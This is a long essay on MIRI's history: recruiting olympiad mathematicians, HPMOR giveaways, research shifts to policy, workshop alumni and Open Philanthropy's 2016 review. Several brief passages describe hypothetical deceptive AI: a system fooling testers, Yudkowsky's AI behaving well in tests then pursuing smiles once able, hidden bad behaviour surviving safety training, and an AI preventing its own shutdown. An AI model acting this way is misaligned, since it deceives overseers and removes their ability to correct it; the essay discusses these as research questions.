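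As evidence, Samin said that nearly everyone of Russian origin working on AI safety had got into it because of the novel, but he gave no count. He added that an IOI gold medallist who was working through a training course in alignment had written to him a few days earlier. The novel is also unusually well known among Russian students of mathematics and computing. Samin said that Russia's largest stockbroker had used it in a New Year advertisement, and he assumed that a fairly high share of pupils at the leading science schools had heard of it. Many Russians who go into AI safety will therefore have read it even if it has no effect on them. The researchers' own accounts of why they changed direction are better evidence than this overlap, but Samin did not collect them systematically.

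On 1 May 2026 Samin published *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR? Our data* on Less Wrong. By July the post had two comments. The survey is useful because little else is known about what recipients thought of the book, but its results should be interpreted cautiously.

Students who request a 2,000-page novel, sometimes because they have already read it, will like it more than olympiad winners in general. People who enjoyed a book are also more likely to answer questions about it. Suppose that 30 per cent of recipients loved the novel and were three times as likely to reply as the others. They would then make up about 56 per cent of the replies, since 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.56. Respondents also know that the survey comes from the people who sent them a free book, so they may be polite about the book.

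Even an unbiased rating would measure only how much readers liked the book. To know whether the giveaway worked, Samin would need a comparison group, as the camps do. Olympiad winners from before the giveaway would make a better comparison than winners who didn't ask for a copy, since the latter may have less interest in the subject. He could find the earlier winners through public lists, and he already has the recipients' addresses.

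### Approaching school students

Most IMO and EGMO contestants are under eighteen. Habryka wrote that anyone trying to change the course of young people's lives should respect their independence and not put them under social pressure they may not have learnt to handle. He was reassured that Yagudin was working through the contests' organisers, who have long experience of looking after minors. He later said in discussion that trying to persuade school students to join the effective altruism community would be wrong. Another supporter of the grant hoped the book would help students think for themselves, and would have been content if some of them concluded that the movement had serious flaws.

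Yagudin, however, wrote in his application that the books would let effective altruists or rationalists "establish initial contact" with about 650 gifted students, and he saw the leaflet and the camps as the next stage. He had also avoided presenting himself to the organisers as an effective altruist because he was "mindful of the reputational risks". This weakens Habryka's reassurance, since organisers can protect their contestants' interests only if they know what a gift is for, and a prize carries the contest's authority. But some organisers had read the novel, and a leaflet, if Yagudin included one, would have made the connection clear to the students.

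Samin was more open with the students. His group's announcement said the novel popularised critical thinking and effective altruism, and students decided for themselves whether to apply. But in the Less Wrong comments on *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, one reader said the plan "screams 'cult tactic'", and asked whether effective altruists were supposed to find valuable people and get them to help the community, or to find valuable projects that help everyone. Samin answered that he wanted capable people to learn about what is probably the most important problem humanity has faced, and to be able to work on it if they chose.

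The objection is weak against the book itself, which a student can ignore, but stronger against the follow-up. Samin wrote that it could be very valuable to "alignment-pill" the recipients, which implies that they should end up agreeing with him. He also told another reader that giving books directly to students was better than placing them in school libraries, partly because the group then had the students' contact details. Students who filled in a form to get a free novel may not have expected the organisers to contact them later about careers in AI safety. Samin could have avoided much of this problem by asking on the form whether applicants wanted to hear more, which would also have shown him which of the 1,500 to write to first.

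## Where the participants and MIRI's research went after 2018

By the time volunteers began giving HPMOR to olympiad students, MIRI was looking for programmers as well as mathematicians. In 2020 its leaders lost hope in the research they had hired the programmers to do, and from 2023 they put policy and public communication first. Most of the workshop guests who became well known in alignment later studied machine learning at other organisations. Newer groups now do much of the formal research and look for mathematicians.

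### Programmers and secrecy, 2017–2020

At the end of 2017, MIRI (2017) told donors that it was interested in hiring exceptional software engineers to try out some of its ideas in code. In November 2018, Soares (2018) explained why in *2018 Update*. He wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", but had since found lines of research on which good engineers could also make progress. It also had more money, and many of its staff were alarmed by how fast machine learning was improving.

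Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps to reduce its errors. The resulting system may work well without anyone understanding how. Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein wanted a different foundation that was as widely useful but designed from the start so that people could understand and direct the result. They tested their intuitions by writing software, much of it in Haskell, a programming language whose compiler checks that a program's parts fit together before the program runs.

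Soares said the aim was the same as before. He called it "deconfusion", which meant learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. Eight plus infinity is still infinity, so a child may subtract infinity from both sides and get 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were almost as confused, but later mathematicians worked out concepts that any student can now learn. He counted logical induction as a success of this kind. It had no practical use, but a few years earlier nobody had any theory of the subject.

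The new work changed what MIRI looked for in recruits. Muehlhauser had wanted people at about the level of IMO medallists. Six years later, Soares wanted people as capable as a very good Google programmer, and told readers they didn't need a doctorate, research experience or "a 1-in-a-million test score". One of the new employees was Edward Kmett, whom MIRI introduced as a prolific Haskell developer.

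MIRI and CFAR ran workshops for such people under the name AI Risk for Computer Scientists. They lasted four and a half days and combined discussions of AI risk with CFAR-style rationality teaching. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI computer scientist who helped with recruiting, admitted only people he thought "probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar". He also ran a programme that paid people to study machine learning for three months. Soares still directed "mathy folks" interested in agent foundations to the Summer Fellows Program or to internships. The program had taken 30 people that summer, and there had been six internships.

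In the same announcement Soares said that MIRI would keep most of its results private by default. He thought that a better theory of alignment might also help people build powerful AI, as probability theory had helped people develop machine learning. He also said that researchers reported thinking more freely when they knew that nobody would share their ideas. The first drawback he listed was that MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers. This was a serious drawback because MIRI had got to know Garrabrant partly through results he posted in public, and newcomers could not contribute to secret research in the same way.

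MIRI still grew, hiring eight research staff in two years against a target of about ten. It expected a ninth to bring the team to 20 in February 2020.

According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, however, the project had "largely failed" by December 2020. Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly given how soon they thought general AI might arrive. He was unsure whether they had done the research badly, chosen too hard a subject, or started from a flawed theory. Outsiders can't say much about this either, because MIRI kept the details private. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, partly because of the pandemic, which was about fifteen times its annual spending when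 Karnofsky interviewed its staff in 2011.

### Public theory in 2020

The two pieces of public work from 2020 that MIRI's leaders found most interesting came from people who had first attended its workshops as guests. Garrabrant wrote one, on what he called Cartesian frames. Vanessa Kosoy, a guest in May 2015, and Alex Appel, a guest in March 2017, developed the other, which they called infra-Bayesianism.

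Standard models of an agent start with a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. In Garrabrant's theory, the boundary depends on how one chooses to describe the situation. A frame is in effect a table in which each row is something the agent might do, each column is a way everything else might be, and each cell is the resulting outcome.

Suppose a door opens only if Ann and Bob both press their buttons. If Ann is the agent, her rows are "press" and "don't press", and Bob's choice is part of the columns. Neither row opens the door in every column, so Ann can't ensure that it opens. If the pair is the agent, the table for the same door has a row "both press", which opens it in every column. MIRI wanted such a theory because an AI system is part of the world it acts on and may contain parts that pursue different goals.

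Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when all of one's hypotheses may be wrong. An ordinary Bayesian spreads probability over a list of possible worlds and can make serious errors if the real world isn't on the list, which is likely when the world is far more complicated than the reasoner. Kosoy's agent can use hypotheses that describe the world only partly. Each hypothesis allows a range of probabilities, and the agent judges an action by its worst expected result within that range.

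For example, suppose a bet pays $10 if an event happens and costs $4 if it doesn't, and the agent knows only that the event's probability is between 0.2 and 0.6. The worst-case expected payoff is 0.2 × $10 − 0.8 × $4 = −$1.20, so the agent declines. Someone who used the middle value would expect 0.4 × $10 − 0.6 × $4 = $1.60 and accept. The cautious agent gives up some good bets, but its guarantee holds as long as the true probability is somewhere in the range.

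### From research to politics, 2021–2026

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and supported its older research on a smaller scale. In January 2024 its new chief executive announced the new plan in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024). MIRI would pursue an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more capable than people, public communication in support of that agreement, and research. Bourgon expected the first two to take priority.

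Bourgon gave two main reasons. First, MIRI's staff had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. Second, the public had been more receptive than they had thought possible. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the Senate majority leader opened a forum by asking participants how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. Bourgon still thought political efforts "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

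He explains in a footnote why this also ended the old plan for finding people. By 2024 Soares and Yudkowsky, two of MIRI's leaders, had concluded that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability. They thought people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to those who came after. Muehlhauser had already guessed in 2012 that almost nobody alive met his criteria for a Friendly AI team.

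Others disagreed. Someone at MIRI wrote in a dissenting note for Bourgon's post that research was what MIRI did better than others in the longer run, and wanted more experimental work and theoretical frameworks that drew on its experience with agent foundations. A commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. Another asked whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could do a job that needed quite different skills. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI said it would continue to support several technical programmes.

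Two months later, in June, it announced the end of the best-known one. Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers (MIRI, 2024). Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team but had grown increasingly doubtful that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it operate independently while MIRI handled its money, but decided against both.

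Demski, a member of the team, described the same event less gently in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024). He wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. Discussions leading to the decision, then grant applications and a job search, had taken up much of his research time that year. Later that year he posted a call for collaborators on tiling agents.

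At the end of 2024 MIRI (2024) had enough money for about two years. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) set out MIRI's case to general readers, and that September Soares and Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, now MIRI's president, told the Brazilian magazine Exame that the United States and China should treat advanced AI chips like nuclear weapons material, with known locations and international monitoring. Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026) describes the book as the point at which he gave up on a technical solution. In October 2026 he was calling on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026).

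MIRI still publishes research, but on a different subject. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that its Technical Governance Team had six papers at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference that summer, and introduces AI StopWatch, a news channel by MIRI's writers and analysts. In 2026 MIRI also gave away 1,000 e-book copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It invited readers to send a copy to themselves, a relative or a friend, whereas the earlier volunteers had given books to olympiad students.

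### What the workshop guests did next

The rosters from November 2012 to July 2018 list about 100 guests and interns. The true number is higher, because MIRI listed only institutions for four workshops in 2016, and the names for April 2017 are missing. The table follows ten people who became prominent in alignment. Each post is followed by a year in which the person held it.

| Guest | First workshop | Affiliation then | Later post | Kind of work |
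|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | November 2012 | UC Berkeley | Head of the Alignment Research Center (2026) | Formal theory |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | September 2013 | MIT and Stanford | Head of Elicit, which makes an AI tool for searching scientific papers (2025) | Mostly outside the field |
| Jacob Hilton | November 2013 | Oxford | Vice-president of research, Alignment Research Center (2026) | Formal theory |
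| Jan Leike | November 2013 | University of Freiburg | Anthropic (2025) | Machine learning |
| Ramana Kumar | November 2013 | Cambridge | DeepMind (2022) | Machine learning |
| Victoria Krakovna | June 2015 | Harvard | Google DeepMind (2025) | Machine learning |
| Owain Evans | August 2015 | MIT | Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley (2025) | Machine learning |
| Evan Hubinger | July 2018 | MIRI, as an intern | Anthropic (2026) | Machine learning |
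| Alex Turner | July 2018 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, UC Berkeley | Google DeepMind (2025) | Machine learning |
| Lawrence Chan | July 2018 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, UC Berkeley | METR, which tests what AI systems can do unaided (2025) | Machine learning |

Seven of the ten went into machine learning, several after working on theory. Leike attended a 2013 workshop on agents that reason about themselves and a 2015 workshop on decision theory. By 2020 he was at DeepMind, where he and Stuart Armstrong, another 2013 guest, studied how an agent can manipulate the process that is supposed to teach it its goals. He then co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which aimed to solve alignment within four years. He left in May 2024, complaining that the team had struggled to get enough computing power, and joined Anthropic the same month. MIRI called the team's closure "extremely concerning".

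Hubinger changed subject while still at MIRI. In 2020, while colleagues were working on Cartesian frames, he compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI using machine-learning techniques similar to existing ones. At Anthropic he has tested whether ordinary safety training can remove bad behaviour that a model has learnt to hide.

Christiano has moved between theory and practice more than anyone else on the list. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method helped make ChatGPT possible. He led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but his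 main job is at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded in 2021.

Besides these ten, MIRI had hired nine of its early guests as researchers by the end of 2017, and Kosoy became a research associate. That makes 20 people whose later work in alignment is easy to establish, or about a fifth of the names on the rosters. The true number is higher, because others, such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Daniel Filan, have also stayed in the field. MIRI doesn't seem to have published an account of what became of all its guests.

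The workshops did not necessarily bring these people into the field either. Christiano was already working with the institute in 2012. Krakovna had helped found the Future of Life Institute a year before her first workshop, and Turner and Chan attended theirs as interns at an AI safety centre. For them, a workshop was a way to meet others with the same interest.

### Formal research and its recruits in 2025–26

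ARC now works on many of the problems that MIRI once did. Its staff study heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proving anything about it. The researchers first treat events as independent, then correct the estimate whenever they find a reason why the events are connected.

Twin primes, an example from the December 2013 workshop, show how this works. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently, both would be prime about once in 190 cases. But a prime n of this size is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3 and larger primes lowers that likelihood somewhat. The corrected estimate is about one in 145, which agrees well with actual counts.

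ARC wants arguments of this sort about neural networks. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a physicist's account of a two-week visit, explains why testing is not enough. If a million tests turn up no catastrophic failure, the tester can be 95 per cent sure only that the failure rate is below about three in a million, a rate far too high for a system that billions of people will use for years.

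But suppose someone understands the system well enough to know that a catastrophe requires three separate conditions, each with a probability below 10^−10. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is below 10^−30, which no amount of testing could have established. If instead one underlying cause tends to produce all three, the chance could be close to 10^−10, and a system trying to deceive its testers might provide such a cause.

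Christiano has said that ARC can't yet fully explain even very small networks, and he gives less than even odds that finding good explanations of large ones will be practical. He defends the work as a backup, because he thinks there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

The visitor had met Mike Winer, a physicist at ARC, at a workshop on AI and physics, and Winer invited him to ARC. He spent his days there working on combinatorics problems at a whiteboard, much as MIRI's guests had done. ARC was especially interested in people with backgrounds in computer science, mathematics and theoretical physics, and usually had a candidate work there for ten weeks before either side decided on a permanent job. At its first workshops, MIRI had only a week or so to judge a guest.

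ARC also finds people through MATS's fellowship for new alignment researchers. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists Christiano and Winer among the mentors, under theoretical alignment and formal methods. Muehlhauser lacked concrete problems to work with in 2012, but ARC has advertised for researchers on the grounds that its work now involves such problems in mathematics, theoretical computer science and machine learning.

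In 2026 ARC started a mathematics contest. ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts competitions, invited entrants to improve on ARC's methods of predicting what simple neural networks with random parameters will do. Entrants work on ARC's own research question, so the contest, unlike an olympiad, doesn't depend on talent for one kind of problem carrying over to another.

Two newer organisations also want a theory of alignment. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) describes Sequent, which is looking for principled reasons to believe that a system that behaves well in training will also behave well on long tasks in the world. Its interests include learning theory, heuristic arguments, and ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers from cryptography and other fields founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, or RESI. They want to define "safe" precisely,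 as cryptographers did with secrecy, and then design systems that provably meet the definition under stated assumptions. RESI also hopes for impossibility results like the Löbian obstacle, which show that no design can meet a given definition.

Researchers from different groups meet at ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment that first took place in Berkeley in 2024.

These groups say little about olympiad results when they describe the people they want. ARC asks for training in particular subjects, and RESI describes its founders as having already turned vague concepts into precise definitions. This is natural, since the adults they hire have degrees and papers to show. The search for exceptional contestants continues mainly at summer camps such as SPARC, where students now meet instructors who work in AI safety.

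AI systems that can do mathematics may change whom these groups need. If AI can supply most of the proofs, the groups will mainly need people who can decide what is worth proving. In his summary of Christiano's lectures, Wiblin wrote that AI is about to start automating AI research "the way it already has maths". Christiano has argued that people should still develop some of the theory in advance, because AI's conceptual work may stay poor for some time after its technical work is good, and because people will have too little time to check unfamiliar ideas in a crisis. In 2026 ARC was hiring both researchers and someone to lead its use of automation.

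## Did recruiting mathematicians make early alignment research formal?

From 2013 to 2016 MIRI mostly published theorems about logic, probability and programs that reason about themselves. It had met many of the people who proved them at its workshops. Recruiting mathematicians is one possible explanation for why alignment research was formal, but there are others.

The recruits may have made the research formal by turning MIRI's vague worries into the kind of problem they knew how to solve. If so, the formal problems should date from the workshops, and recruits with different training should have led MIRI to different research.

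MIRI may instead have had a formal style already and recruited people who suited it. If so, we would expect the problems to predate the workshops, the staff to have set the topics, and guests who didn't share the staff's interests to have dropped out.

Or the formal style and the recruiting may both have followed from a belief that people need a theory of safe AI before they try to build it. If so, the staff should have held this belief before they had workshops or theorems. People with the same training who didn't share it should have done other work, and MIRI should have looked for different people whenever it gave theory less weight.

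### Which problems were older than the workshops

Most of the problems were older than the workshops. Slepnev had turned Dai's decision theory into a question about formal proof before 2012. One adviser whose views appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) thought MIRI's interest in logical uncertainty also went back to Dai. Demski and Fallenstein were working on probabilities for logical statements in 2012, before either came to a workshop. MIRI describes even the results of April 2013 as improvements on earlier work by LaVictoire and Fallenstein.

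The institute also believed in theory before it began recruiting mathematicians. In February 2011 its staff told Karnofsky that groundwork in decision theory had to come before any attempt to build a Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky planned his own work in that order.

Most of the early problems were stated only in words. In 2011 MIRI's staff could ask how a program might rewrite itself without changing its goal, but they couldn't say exactly what made this difficult. By 2013 Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Fallenstein had connected the question to Löb's theorem and found partial solutions. The mathematicians took problems that the staff had already chosen and made them exact enough to work on.

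MIRI had also only recently decided to concentrate on these problems. For most of its history it had spent much of its time on strategy (how advanced AI might develop and what to do about it), building a community and teaching rationality. Muehlhauser changed his mind in favour of technical research at the beginning of 2013, a few weeks after the first workshop.

### Formal problems as a way to attract people

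Muehlhauser explained this change on 27 October 2013, when he and Yudkowsky discussed MIRI's strategy with Karnofsky and two Stanford scientists, SPARC founder Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later cofounded Anthropic. Karnofsky began by saying that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy.

In the transcript that MIRI (2014) published, Muehlhauser gave several reasons for doing technical research. He said that nobody else would do it and that academics responded to it better than to strategy. He also thought some strategic questions would become clear only to people who tried to design the systems. Finally, he said technical research attracted "higher-g thinkers" more easily (g is psychologists' term for general intelligence). He hoped to interest them in strategy once they had come for the mathematics, and he was inviting workshop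 participants to a reading group on the draft of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

MIRI chose formal research partly because it expected such research to bring in mathematicians, so the wish to recruit affected the style of its research before most of the recruits arrived. None of the three explanations quite accounts for this. A Less Wrong reader, apparently Dai, asked why MIRI didn't draw talented people into strategy directly, and pointed out that people who came for the theory might become interested in making AI more capable instead.

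Yudkowsky had a different reason for stating problems formally. He expected few academics to turn a plain-English description into a well-defined problem, so he thought MIRI would have to make each problem "80% or 50% solved" before giving it to anyone else. According to the summary of disagreements published with the transcript (MIRI 2014), Steinhardt and Amodei thought an English description was enough, because academics learn to formalise problems once they understand them.

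According to notes from MIRI (2014), Steinhardt told Muehlhauser in another conversation, on 21 January 2014, that culture and language separated MIRI from other researchers more than the length of its arguments did. He would have started from the errors in existing software and the growing use of autonomous systems. Muehlhauser said he had once drafted such an introduction, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people weren't excited by it. MIRI could therefore have presented the same concern as an engineering problem, and might then have attracted a different group.

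### What happened when the guests changed

MIRI's staff gave each workshop a theme and opened it with tutorials, so guests had the most influence within that theme. Twenty of the 34 guests in the first series came to only one of its seven workshops, but several of them, including Jan Leike and Ramana Kumar, returned for other workshops between 2015 and 2017. Attending only one workshop in the series is therefore weak evidence that a guest didn't share the staff's interests. MIRI later said it had needed researchers whose taste was extremely close to its staff's, which fits the idea that it selected people who suited its style.

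The workshops of autumn 2016 are a better test, because MIRI held one on logic and decision theory between two on machine learning. Five people attended all three: Ryan Carey, Garrabrant, Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Taylor. In October they discussed how a system learns concepts. In November the topics included decision theories that arise when an agent with a different decision theory rewrites itself. In December they returned to machine learning, including generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. The same people worked on each workshop's topics, so their training can't have determined the style of their research.

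The machine-learning programme is better evidence that recruits mattered. Taylor, who led it, joined in August 2015 and was, according to Open Philanthropy, the only staff member with much practical machine-learning experience. MIRI announced the programme nine months later and then began inviting guests with the right background. After Taylor and LaVictoire left in 2017, MIRI's priorities moved back towards agent foundations. One hire with different training seems to have changed about half of MIRI's research for a year. This suggests that a staff with more people like her would have produced different research.

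MIRI's later changes fit the third explanation. It began looking for good programmers once its leaders thought writing software could advance their research, and it hired for policy and communication after they lost hope in a technical solution.

### The camps and the book

The students at SPARC's first camp in 2012 were too young to affect the early research. A seventeen-year-old there would normally have finished a first degree in 2017, the year after *Logical Induction* appeared. Any early influence must have come through instructors who also attended the workshops, chiefly Christiano, Critch and Stiennon. Christiano was already working with the institute before the first camp, so SPARC may have strengthened these connections but didn't create them.

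By the time the first students could have received their copies from the 2019 book giveaway, MIRI had been looking for programmers for more than a year. Yudkowsky had begun publishing his novel in 2010, though, and Muehlhauser thought many mathematicians were reading it. People who contacted MIRI because they liked the novel presumably already liked Yudkowsky's way of thinking, so it probably selected people who suited the existing style.

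### What people with similar training did elsewhere

Christiano and Steinhardt had both competed at international olympiads, Christiano in mathematics and Steinhardt in informatics. Both had helped found SPARC and were worried about advanced AI. But Steinhardt wanted to make AI safe with statistics, and said at the October 2013 meeting that he wasn't sure mathematicians had the best skills for the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper about accidents in machine-learning systems, is the best-known early paper on the practical side of the field. Three of its six authors, Christiano, Steinhardt and John Schulman, came from the circle around the SPARC olympiad camp, where Schulman also taught. Amodei and Christopher Olah were two of the others.

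The most committed supporters of the formal approach weren't mathematicians by training. Yudkowsky had no degree, and Soares had studied computer science and economics. So an olympiad background was neither necessary nor sufficient for work in MIRI's style. These are only a few people, but they differed more in what they believed than in what they had studied, as the third explanation predicts.

A belief in theory explains why MIRI wanted mathematics, but not why so much of the mathematics was logic. Steinhardt also wanted a theory, but one based on statistics and the limits of computation. Unlike *Logical Induction*, MIRI's early papers had little to do with statistics. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* partly explains the focus on logic. It divides the work into three challenges and says that designing highly reliable agents offered the most questions on which researchers could make progress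 immediately. But which questions look tractable depends on what the researchers know, and by then MIRI had spent two years inviting people who knew logic. The recruits probably influenced the research most through such judgements.

### Proof or testing

The other reason for the logic was Yudkowsky's concern about programs that modify themselves, which took up much of the October 2013 conversation. In Amodei's summary, everyone agreed that it would be very hard to predict what a general AI would do, but Yudkowsky responded by trying harder for something like proof, and Steinhardt by relying more on statistics.

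Yudkowsky said he trusted statistical guarantees only under the conditions where they applied. If someone draws 1,000 items from a well-mixed barrel and finds no defects, the chance that the next is defective is about one in 1,000. That estimate doesn't hold for a different barrel, and a superintelligent system would have options that no test of a weaker version had covered. His example was an AI that makes people happy while that is its only way to make them smile. If smiles are its real goal, it will behave well in every test, then cover the world with smiling faces once it can.

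Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. Steinhardt said that the world changes all the time, so a system that couldn't cope with change would stop working long before it became dangerous. Amodei suggested that an AI's safety might be related to whether it worked at all. Yudkowsky replied that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but that working doesn't make it safe.

He defended this by distinguishing beliefs from goals. If a fault gives a system a false belief, its predictions fail and the rest of the system can detect the error. If a fault changes a tenth of its goals, nothing in the world contradicts the new goals, so the rest of the system can't detect the change. This is a strong reply to the claim that dangerous flaws would reveal themselves, but it doesn't show that proof is the right remedy, because a proof also needs a correct statement of the goals.

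The two sides disagreed less about proof and statistics than it may seem. Yudkowsky was happy to use statistical learning for a part of the system such as vision, and he didn't expect anyone to prove theorems about the outside world. He wanted proofs about the system's reasoning, so that it wouldn't run a separate risk of error each time it rewrote itself.

### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy made the most thorough outside assessment of this work in 2016, while deciding whether to fund MIRI. MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months. They were mainly by newer staff, as Open Philanthropy had requested, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. Four were about logical uncertainty and one was about programs that reason about themselves.

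Two of the funder's four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei) reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also reviewed them. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's reasons for its research.

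Open Philanthropy published anonymous reviews of three papers. The advisers had to say how promising each paper was compared with other approaches to AI safety.

| Paper | Outside reviewers | Advisers' published ratings |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | One, who called it an important milestone | "Fairly typical"; "Less promising than usual" |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Two, neither much impressed | Between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual" |
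| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Two, both critical | "Less promising than usual" or "No special claim to relevance" |

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had both attended the Oxford workshop in 2013, wrote the paper that did best. They built software that lets a theorem prover reason about its own proofs, to any chosen depth, if it accepts strong enough assumptions about sets. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. By contrast, a reviewer of the paper on delays thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two.

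One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* noted that its algorithm takes doubly exponential time. If the time is 2^(2^n) steps, then n = 5 takes about four billion steps and n = 6 about 18 billion billion. The reviewer also asked how the probabilities would help someone who had to stop the algorithm early, since there was probably no general way to tell how close they were to their final values. After looking at two or three other MIRI papers, the reviewer called the researchers "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but was enthusiastic about the general subject.

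Open Philanthropy concluded that the work so far matched what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally didn't think solving MIRI's problems was crucial for safety. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

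The funder decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 for one year instead. Some of its reasons concerned recruitment more than theorems. It thought MIRI would increase the number of technical people working on AI risk without taking many from better places, and noted that MIRI had helped start CFAR and SPARC. But it believed MIRI's way of communicating had made some mainstream researchers more reluctant to work on the problem.

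### MIRI's replies

MIRI (2016) told its supporters that the reviews were "generally negative" and that the criticisms were reasonable. It argued that the two weaker papers mattered because trying to combine their results led to logical induction. One showed how to keep the probabilities of related statements consistent and the other how to learn from patterns, but the simple ways of doing each didn't work together.

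Before the reviews came in, Soares wrote down a 20 per cent chance that outside reviewers would rate *Inductive Coherence* as good, 8 per cent for the paper on delays, and 10 per cent for *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*. Reviewers were unenthusiastic about the first two, as he expected, but he was too pessimistic about the third.

Soares's forecast affects how much we can learn from the reviews. Suppose outside reviewers fail to admire a valuable paper of this kind 80 per cent of the time and a worthless one 95 per cent of the time. After an unenthusiastic review, someone who had thought the paper equally likely to be valuable or worthless should lower the chance that it is valuable only from 50 to about 46 per cent, since 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95) ≈ 0.46. But this applies only to the outside reviewers' general impressions. The advisers knew MIRI's arguments well, and specific complaints about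 proofs and running times count just as much even though Soares expected them.

Soares (2016), replying to the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. He wrote that MIRI used logic because it was the main tool mathematicians had for making exact statements such as "this program outputs 7". Any general AI would have to reason about calculations it couldn't finish, and MIRI wanted to study how to do this well in the simplest setting.

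Yudkowsky's comments, which Soares attached, are more surprising given the 2012 search for IMO-level talent. He wrote that most progress in the field came from getting people to see that a problem was open. His example was the off switch. People joke that the person holding an AI's off switch would be in danger, but Stuart Armstrong had gone further and proposed "utility indifference", which means designing the AI's goals so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing its own shutdown. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found that the proposal failed, but Yudkowsky thought it had still taught people what the problem was. He said complicated proofs were a sign that MIRI was "flailing around", and expected useful solutions to have cores simple enough to explain in three paragraphs. If so, MIRI needed people who could find the right question at least as much as people who could prove difficult theorems,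 as one of Muehlhauser's readers had argued in 2012.

### The best case for each side

A system that has to rely on approximations needs them to approximate a method that works. Soares's best argument was that if an ideal method fails when it reasons about itself, approximations to it will probably fail too, whether or not they use logic. For example, if a program queries a predictor about what it will do next and then does the opposite, the predictor will be wrong whether it uses proofs or a neural network. It would therefore help designers to learn which kinds of self-reference are reliable before depending on them.

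MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) credits Taylor with writing up the main motivations for the formal research. She distinguished reasoning that designers understand from reasoning that their system develops for itself. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, understood its search method and how it learnt by playing itself, but not how its trained networks judged a position. If a powerful AI develops its important reasoning for itself, its designers can't check that reasoning directly. A theory of good reasoning might let them keep more of it in the part of the system they understand.

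The critics' best argument is that nobody was going to build AI that way. An adviser who reviewed *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* expected developers to train systems to reason well and to test their reliability by experiment. Another adviser argued that researchers would learn more from studying real systems, and gave the example of Q-learning, a common method by which programs learn the value of their actions. If two actions are both worth 0, and the program's estimate of each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the higher estimate will be +1 in three cases out of four, so the program's estimate for its best action will average 0.5. Double Q-learning corrects this overestimate by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to evaluate it. The adviser thought good research on faulty reasoning should look like this. Soares agreed that such work was valuable, but said machine-learning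 researchers would do it without MIRI.

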